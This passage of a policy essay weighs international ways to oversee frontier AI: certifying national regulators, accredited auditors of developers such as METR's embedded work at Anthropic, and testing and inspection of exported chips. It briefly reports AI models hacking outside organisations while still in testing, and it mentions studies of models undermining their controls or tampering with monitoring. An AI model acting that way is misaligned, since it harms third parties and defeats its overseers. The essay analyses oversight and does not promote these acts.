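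The timing of oversight also matters. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organisations in 2026 while the companies were still testing them. A regulator that examined models only before release would have been too late to prevent these attacks. Trager and colleagues partly anticipated this, since their licences cover training as well as release.

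Advocates of certifying countries answer the wider objection by saying that it does not replace testing models. Before a country licensed a frontier model, the developer or a third party would have to evaluate its risks. A foreign official would then have to trust the evaluation, the regulator who accepted it and the reviewers who certified the regulator. The international organisation can improve the regulator but has much less influence over the evaluation.

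### A leading country that refuses review

Trade restrictions would be hard to use against the United States. Trager and colleagues count 16 significant machine-learning systems from American developers in 2022, eight from British developers and three from Chinese developers, with no other country above two. A country that barred American AI would have cut itself off from much of the field. A threat to withhold chips would also put little pressure on the United States, because American companies design the most sought-after ones.

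The paper offers leading countries several reasons to join. These countries want AI to be safe and want to sell it abroad. Their own regulators would guard their companies' secrets, and reserved board seats would give them extra influence. If they still declined, a smaller group could start without them and expand later, though Trager and colleagues warn that such a club would have less legitimacy elsewhere. They also admit that the interests of the permanent members of the UN Security Council diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, where shared aims made cooperation easier. The paper gives an undecided government good reasons to join, but it gives other countries no way to press one that has refused.

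### The import ban under trade law

Barring a product because of where its AI was trained resembles the discrimination that trade treaties forbid. Trager and colleagues rely on exceptions in those treaties. World Trade Organization members may restrict trade in goods or services where necessary to protect life or health, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised trade barrier. They may also take action that they consider necessary for their essential security interests. But in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could review whether the conditions for the security exception were met.

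A panel testing whether a ban is necessary would weigh how important the public interest is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much trade the ban blocks, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that public safety is easily important enough, and that a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass the whole test if it worked.

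The hardest legal question looks to be whether an alternative would restrict trade less. A developer in an uncertified country could offer a certificate for its own model, from a laboratory the importing country already trusts, and argue that accepting it would be such an alternative. The importing country would have to reply that no certificate for a frontier model is reliable enough yet. Poor model tests would therefore strengthen the legal case for judging countries instead of models, but they would also leave less evidence for judging those countries.

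### Tracing AI through a supply chain

The paper defines the scope of the import ban in three different ways. Its summary applies the ban to goods whose supply chains "embody" AI from uncertified countries, while a later passage mentions only "relevant AI products". A list of states' duties extends the ban to any AI involved in developing a product. Under this broadest version, a European carmaker would have to know which model a Brazilian supplier's engineer had used to write the software for a brake sensor.

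Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody systems, in which auditors follow goods from one owner to the next. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, uses one because certified wood looks like any other wood. They add that firms can mark digital files to show who owns them and whether anyone has tampered with them. Such marks help with honest suppliers, but text or code loses its mark when somebody retypes it, and a developer can train a new model on an old one's answers. Companies can also download a foreign developer's published model without it passing through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control rules would have to evolve.

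Licensed data centres offer a better starting point. A regulator that knows which machines trained a model can vouch for where it was trained, and an importer can ask for that record. This would work for models and AI services sold directly, and for products such as the stadium system that depend on an identifiable model, but not for the brake sensor. An enforceable ban would therefore have to be much narrower than the paper's summary suggests.

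### The Call for Control of September 2026

Governments have since taken up part of the idea. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

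Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Italy and Poland had not signed either, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

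Some of the absentees had plans of their own. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that France might prefer initiating a text to co-signing one, and reported that Britain's prime minister wanted to develop standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The day before the launch, senior American and Chinese officials had promised each other further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

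The Call is not binding. It sets up no agency, names no capability thresholds and creates no compulsory global testing (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also doesn't define "verification", which could mean checking that governments enforce their rules, as under the 2023 proposal, or inspecting companies and data centres directly. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). InfoCom reported that Stubb personally favoured a similar body within the UN, though he left its form open.

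Trager and colleagues argued against using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare, and the agency refers violations to the Security Council, which is slow and highly politicised. An exact copy for AI would exempt the countries with the most advanced models from inspection, and the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

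The signatories also attach no penalty to a bad result, and the text mentions neither import bans nor chip exports. Germany and Spain, which both signed, could not impose an import ban alone, because the EU makes trade policy for all its members, and France, Italy and Poland would have a vote.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law. Trager and colleagues had cited a faster precedent, the convention that established ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944. They hoped governments would settle the AI organisation's structure within six months of a global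 summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and almost three years later the signatories of the Call were still asking UN members to explore the idea.

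## The case for accredited auditors of AI developers

The signatories of the Call for Control want an institution that does not exist yet, but private auditors already work inside two leading American developers. Supporters of private auditing argue that regulators anywhere could use one good auditor's report on a frontier developer, much as investors in many countries use the same audit of a company's accounts.

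Supporters of accredited auditors argue that only a developer's own files and staff can show how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what employees do with it before release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the incidents AI companies admitted to in 2026 included the hacking of an Australian government website. Some of that year's break-ins happened before the models were released, so a regulator in Canberra would have had no product on sale to inspect.

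Sharing an auditor would also save effort. The developer would go through one examination and show its secrets to one team, whose report all the governments could read. If twenty governments each sent their own inspectors, it would have to do this twenty times.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that already examine models, including METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research. They know the work well, and their employers would gain from a rule requiring such audits.

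The plan applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available and whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are private. Auditors would look at four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior by AI systems; theft or sabotage of models and data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

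Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading. An auditor might find the public chatbot well guarded while employees use a stronger version without filters. The company might relax a filter a week after the test. Thieves might copy the model's weights from a poorly protected data centre and run it without safeguards. The auditor therefore has to look at the models, the computing hardware and how managers make decisions.

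Auditors would assess a developer against its own safety policies, the regulations that apply to it and the industry's best practice, though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet. The Australian government would therefore get a report on whether an American company had kept its promises and obeyed, say, Californian law. To have the company checked against an Australian rule, Australia would have to write the rule and get the auditor to apply it.

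### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust a report. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, with the option of switching off its filters; its written reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
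| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems and part of their inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| High (AAL-3) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model in full; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
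| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, chips and buildings, which several independent teams inspect at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The Australian government could conclude from a limited-assurance report that a few weeks of standard tests had found no glaring danger in one system. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was among the first audits of this kind. METR used public evidence, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a limited-assurance audit, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so an unfavorable report is more useful to a foreign regulator than a favorable one.

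For moderate assurance, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own safety tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers get. The Australian government could then conclude that the developer had followed its stated procedure for that release and had not been careless, but it would still have to assume that the developer was not lying. That may be enough when buying software for a tax office, but less so when the developer has a strong reason to hide something.

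With high assurance, the auditor accounts for the company's computing power and can say that no large training run is missing from the records. The Australian government could rely on such a report for most purposes, even if it had doubts about the developer. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They designed the top level of assurance for that reader, with arms control in mind, and suggest that the United States and China might one day use it to check each other.

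They wrote in January 2026 that only limited assurance was achievable immediately. They expected moderate assurance by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. This timetable is a problem for foreign governments, which need the higher levels most. If the US government doubts a moderate-assurance report, it can demand documents from the company or question its managers under oath. The Australian government has no such power over a company in San Francisco, so it needs a stronger audit to reach the same confidence.

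A report would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to expire when they change.

### Independence and the auditors' own overseer

Under the plan, lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and their firms could not sell consulting services to that company. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. Since an auditor might still soften a report to win the next contract, someone other than the developer would have to pay for audits at the high level.

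A limit on income from any one client is harder to set. In other fields the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers, with equal fees from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to reach 10%. Few developers are close to the frontier, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also have other kinds of clients.

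They also propose a body to audit the auditors. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would set standards, repeat some audits to see whether the results agreed, and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. Several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove members of its board. If Australia were one of them, it would have some say over who audits American developers, which no American agency is likely to offer it.

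### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Developers need a reason to accept audits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes protecting them from some lawsuits. A government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer could opt in by showing one of these bodies that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could no longer sue it for damages under tort law.

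The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, under government oversight and with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. Ball thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly to a technology whose developers update their models almost weekly. He also prefers certifying companies to certifying models, for much the same reasons as Brundage and colleagues.

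The bargain makes sense inside one legal system but offers much less to people in other countries, and could even leave them worse off than if the developer had no certificate. Suppose a criminal used a certified American model to shut down a Melbourne hospital's computers. If the hospital sued the developer in an American court, the certificate might defeat its claim. The American law would not bind an Australian court, but the hospital might struggle to collect the damages that court awarded in the United States.

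The Australian government would not learn much from the certificate either. A private body would have chosen the standard with American lawsuits in mind, and a rival body might have chosen a different one, so two certified developers might not be comparable. A developer without a certificate might be careless, or might not want the protection from lawsuits. Australia could copy the scheme and offer protection in its own courts to developers certified by bodies it had authorised. The certificates would then be written for its purposes, but its citizens would lose their right to sue those developers.

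Brundage and colleagues take no firm position on such shields, but they warn that a broad one, granted for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither American company got legal protection for letting auditors in during 2026. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

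Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

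Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, is at this tier, so Anthropic could block SecureBio's report but not METR's. If SecureBio's report did not appear, a reader in Canberra could not tell whether it was late or Anthropic had blocked it.

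METR's November 2026 publications give an idea of what reaches the public. They came from an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence could support several interpretations. Canberra can read METR's view but cannot judge whether another expert would have reached it.

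Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies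 the inner workings of models, will publish its findings, but ITPro reports that it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo is limited in both what it can see and what it can publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of the publication terms. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so the Australian government might learn that information was missing without learning what it was.

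Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Boise State Public Radio reported both positions in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

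METR's work at Anthropic looks close to moderate assurance in time and access, and Apollo's pilot is a narrower version of that work. None of these reports is a certificate, because no authority has set a requirement to certify against. The developers also chose the auditors. METR takes no payment from them, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

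### Who would approve the auditors

Three American proposals from 2026 would give the government very different powers over who may audit.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that federal examiners do all the auditing of AI developers at first. They would check whether a developer follows its published safety plan, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the plan meets federal minimum standards, which it calls adequacy. Private verifiers could later take over compliance checks, one type of risk at a time, once an official certifies that enough competent firms exist. Only the government could accredit the verifiers or judge adequacy.

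In the final phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, which would also cap each verifier's income from any one developer. ARI rejects the central bargain in Ball's plan, so passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

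Sexton (2026), in the think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, argues that either government or private examiners could vet every frontier model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, could do it if Congress raised its budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, or licensed private firms could do it instead. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would use private verifiers, because it would not require anyone to decide before release whether a model was safe enough. Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

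Anthropic has proposed the least demanding rules. Under a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, October 2026). Without licensing, Canberra would have to judge each evaluator's competence and honesty for itself.

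A US licence would not settle whether Australia can rely on an auditor, either. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which cut off access to the model worldwide. Sexton writes that officials acted after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A foreign government that had built services on Fable 5 might hesitate to rely on auditors licensed by the same officials.

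ARI wrote only for the United States, but its distinction between compliance and adequacy is also useful abroad. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised is a question of fact with the same answer in every country, while whether those tests were enough depends on how much risk a country will accept. Australia could take the facts from an American auditor and judge adequacy itself, much like an importing country under a mutual recognition agreement. It would need to see enough of the auditor's findings to make that judgement.

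### Secrets that cannot cross borders

The auditor may be unable to send those findings. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors, some of them in countries whose regulators might want to read it. A list of ways around a model's safeguards would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, so an Australian member of the audit team might be excluded from parts of the audit. Sexton expects even American private verifiers to have more trouble than a government agency in getting classified information.

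Auditors who hold many companies' secrets also attract thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

One reply is that a summary is enough for foreign governments. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair. METR did something similar in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

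Summaries can also contain bad news. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report understated how fast research was accelerating. The Australian government could act on a warning like that without seeing the evidence, but a reassuring summary is harder to use because its value depends on how thoroughly METR looked.

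Under the graded disclosure that Brundage and colleagues propose, some readers would get more than a summary. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and other relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. Brundage and colleagues do not say whether a foreign regulator counts as relevant. Australia could settle the question for its own purchases by refusing to buy a model until its officials had read the lightly redacted report.

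Where even that is too sensitive to send, foreign officials could read documents in a guarded room at the company, as outside teams do before a merger, and leave with notes that the company had checked. Software can offer a similar arrangement. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side run tests without seeing the other's secrets, though so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Because the institute belongs to a foreign government, the trial is a modest precedent for Canberra.

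For more than a decade, China kept the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), from inspecting the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2022, after Congress had passed a law under which Chinese companies could lose their American listings, China agreed to let American inspectors examine the audit files in Hong Kong. The PCAOB announced that December that it had gained full access. Australia, a much smaller market, would have far less leverage to obtain similar access.

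## The case for inspecting and testing chip shipments

Checking chips raises fewer secrecy problems than auditing AI developers. A laboratory can measure a chip without reading anybody's messages, and an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they compute. Checks also look cheap compared with the price of the chips. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* put the price of an Nvidia H200 at around $27,000, so a $27 check would add 0.1% to the cost of each chip.

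Since 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has required laboratory testing for licences to export H200-class chips to China or Macau. Supporters of third-party checks want to go further and send accredited inspectors to the data centres where exported chips end up.

### What the laboratory certifies

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. The laboratory compares its four measurements of a chip's speed and memory with the exporter's licence application, not with the rule's limits. If the application gave a processing score of 15,000 and the laboratory measured 16,000, the shipment would fail even though 16,000 is within the limit of 21,000.

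The bureau set no minimum sample size for the laboratory's tests. By the 3/n rule, a laboratory that tests 300 random chips from a batch of 10,000 and finds none above the declared figures can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 chips (1%) in the batch exceed them. If it tested only 30 and found none, the limit would rise to nearly 1,000, yet it could issue the same certificate. This may not matter much for genuine H200s, which should perform alike, but a small sample could miss a few crates of a more powerful model.

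To qualify, a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not have a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives the bureau its name and address.

The bureau wrote in its introduction to the rule that laboratories must be free of "any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". The binding text is narrower. A laboratory that earned most of its income by testing other Nvidia products would seem to satisfy it, as long as it had no stake in Nvidia and gained nothing from the H200 sale except its fee.

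If the bureau disqualifies a laboratory, exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they tell the bureau of a qualified replacement. Exporters therefore have some reason to avoid a laboratory with a poor reputation in Washington.

In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that testing will verify the product's "performance and security". But in its summary of the rule, the bureau mentions only performance specifications, and none of the figures that the laboratory must confirm concerns security. A foreign official who had read only the press release might wrongly conclude that somebody had searched the chips for hidden functions, which Chinese regulators have raised as a concern with Nvidia.

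### Few shipments and no named laboratory

Contract manufacturers in Taiwan make the H200, so testing it in the United States requires a detour. The government takes a 25% cut of the sales, and the detour lets it collect that money as a tariff when the chips enter the country, according to Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales*. At $27,000 per chip, the tariff is about $6,750. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives the tariff as the reason for routing the chips through an American laboratory. A lawyers' article, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), also says the tariff is expected to be due when the chips arrive for testing.

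A laboratory in Taiwan could have measured the same four figures. Testing in the United States helps the bureau because it can supervise a laboratory there more easily, but the location does not make the test any more thorough for a reader in another country.

Shipments began slowly. In February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By 14 July there had been "minimal exports", according to testimony by the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Another report from the same hearing said that a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

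The first sizeable deliveries came in August, after China began issuing import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent were to get about 10,000 chips each, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Their combined 20,000 is about 5% of the more than 400,000 chips that Washington had reportedly approved for those two companies and Alibaba.

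No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it tested any of these chips. The rule requires the exporter to name the laboratory to the bureau but not to anyone else. A foreign government that wanted to rely on one of the certificates would have to ask Nvidia or the bureau who signed it.

### Where the chips go after the test

An H200 performs the same in a university as in a military laboratory, so the bureau relies on the exporter's statements about where a chip will go. Besides making statements about military use and security, the exporter must list any remote users with ties to seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It must also confirm that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

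The Commerce Department approved New Matrix, a Chinese company, to buy Nvidia chips, but *The New York Times* found its listed address in an industrial park near Beijing empty, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The park's property managers had no record of the company. Corporate filings linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. A laboratory could test every chip New Matrix ordered and certify them all accurately without finding any of these warning signs.

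Most known diversion happened outside licensed sales to China. Smugglers bought chips in other countries, where no laboratory test applies, and moved them on. Two widely quoted estimates of the amount use different units. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" had reached the mainland by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

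An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A hundred smuggled chips, each twice as powerful as an H100, count as 100 in one estimate and 200 in the other. The estimates also cover different periods, one a single year and the other longer, so they don't contradict each other. Epoch AI's highest figure is more than five times its lowest, which suggests that nobody knows much about where exported chips are. Both estimates imply that inspectors may have more reason to visit a data centre in Malaysia than to test a crate of chips in California.

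### What government inspectors manage

The bureau does send its own officers to check on exported goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. The findings lead to a rating of "favorable" if everything was in order, "unfavorable" if something was wrong, or "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the buyer refused access.

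Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the bureau selected 642 such verifications in China and Hong Kong, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). American exporters made about 9.3 million shipments there in the same period, so the bureau selected roughly one in 14,600 for a check. The 9.3 million include all kinds of goods, most of them harmless, and the bureau aims its checks at risky shipments.

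The bureau's handling of shipments after it had selected them is harder to excuse. The inspector general found 99 of the 642 verifications still open in the bureau's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list that the bureau uses to screen later licences. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit because the computer system could not alert them. The bureau accepted the inspector general's recommendations and either added the missing companies to the watch list or opened preliminary investigations.

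The bureau has even less capacity for chips than these figures suggest. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Private inspectors could make many more visits. But the inspector general's findings concern what officials did with inspection results, and a private auditor's report of missing chips would go to the same office.

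### The end of approved data centres

Until November 2026, the bureau could also vet a foreign data centre once, under the data-centre validated end-user authorisation, and let it receive advanced chips without a new licence for each sale. The operator had to keep an inventory and report twice a year. Of all the bureau's instruments, this was the closest to a site certificate, though the bureau issued it, not a third party.

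An interim rule that took effect on 19 November abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain companies with American ties. The commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporters also need a licence for the United Arab Emirates unless the sale involves only pre-approved parties.

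The rule now also requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the H200 rule's limit of 21,000 each. Operators cannot get under the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings if the sites work as a single pool.

Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data centre in Johor that wants American chips therefore has a reason to document its customers well, and could do so with an outside auditor's report. The fate of the old programme shows that an operator can lose its approval under a foreign government's rule when the rule changes.

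### Security consultants in the Gulf

The bureau has already brought in a private third party at some large foreign sites. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III under an American export licence, with a security consultant that the Commerce Department approved. That consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, also wrote the main account of the arrangement, *Verifying the Stack* (2026). The firm discloses its role and asks readers to allow for its interest. For G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, it discloses only that its practice helped design and implement the controls while at another firm.

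In the model Alvarez & Marsal describes, the consultant is involved from the design of the system onwards. Operators track chips by serial number, screen each person who wants to use them, authorise use project by project, and control what happens to trained models. The consultant monitors this continuously and reports to the government. KAUST built its controls on a committee that had been reviewing research projects on its machines since 2009.

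Unlike an inspector who counts servers, a consultant on site can see who is using the chips, but this is expensive. Alvarez & Marsal expects a large programme that starts from nothing to need one to three years and a single-digit percentage of its total cost, which is still small compared with losing an export licence.

Alvarez & Marsal offers the two Gulf sites as proof that the model works. It cites Shaheen III, which ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026 and met its deadlines, and G42, which produced strong AI models under its controls. These examples show that heavy supervision need not slow a data centre down. But the firm gives no count of attempts or detections, so we can't tell how often the controls catch a forbidden user. The firm calls the sites "flagship proofs, not yet a population" and notes that both had unusual political backing and individually negotiated licences.

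Independence is another weak point, because a consultant that helps design the controls and later certifies them is partly judging its own work. Alvarez & Marsal lists accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability among the questions that others should settle. Until those questions are settled, a Saudi ministry reading the consultant's report would learn only that a firm acceptable to the US government thought KAUST was meeting US conditions.

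### Accredited export auditors

Grunewald's proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would require importers of certain goods, including AI chips, to hire a third-party export auditor accredited by the bureau. The auditor might be an accounting firm, an inspection company such as SGS, a manufacturer or a new company. It would submit an audit plan for approval, visit data centres at random, check the number of servers against the records and examine a few machines closely. The bureau could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

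The bureau could require audits as a condition of a licence, or waive the licence for buyers who accept them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. He had counted on the bureau's experience with its validated end-user programme, but the data-centre version of that programme no longer exists. However, the licences now needed for Southeast Asia give the bureau more opportunities to require audits.

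No accreditation system existed in September, when *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveyed the field. Grunewald is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

### The arithmetic of inspection

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year.

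Let p be the chance that an auditor visits a chip's site in a given month, d the chance that a visit reveals the diversion, and m the number of months. The chance that one month passes without detection is 1 − pd. If the months are independent, the chance of detection within m months is

1 − (1 − pd)^m

Suppose every visit to the site reveals the diversion, so that d = 1. For a 95% chance of detection within six months, (1 − p)^6 must equal 0.05, which makes p about 0.39. Auditors would have to visit sites holding about 39% of all the chips every month. With 70 visits a month per million chips, the average visited site would need to hold about 5,600 chips.

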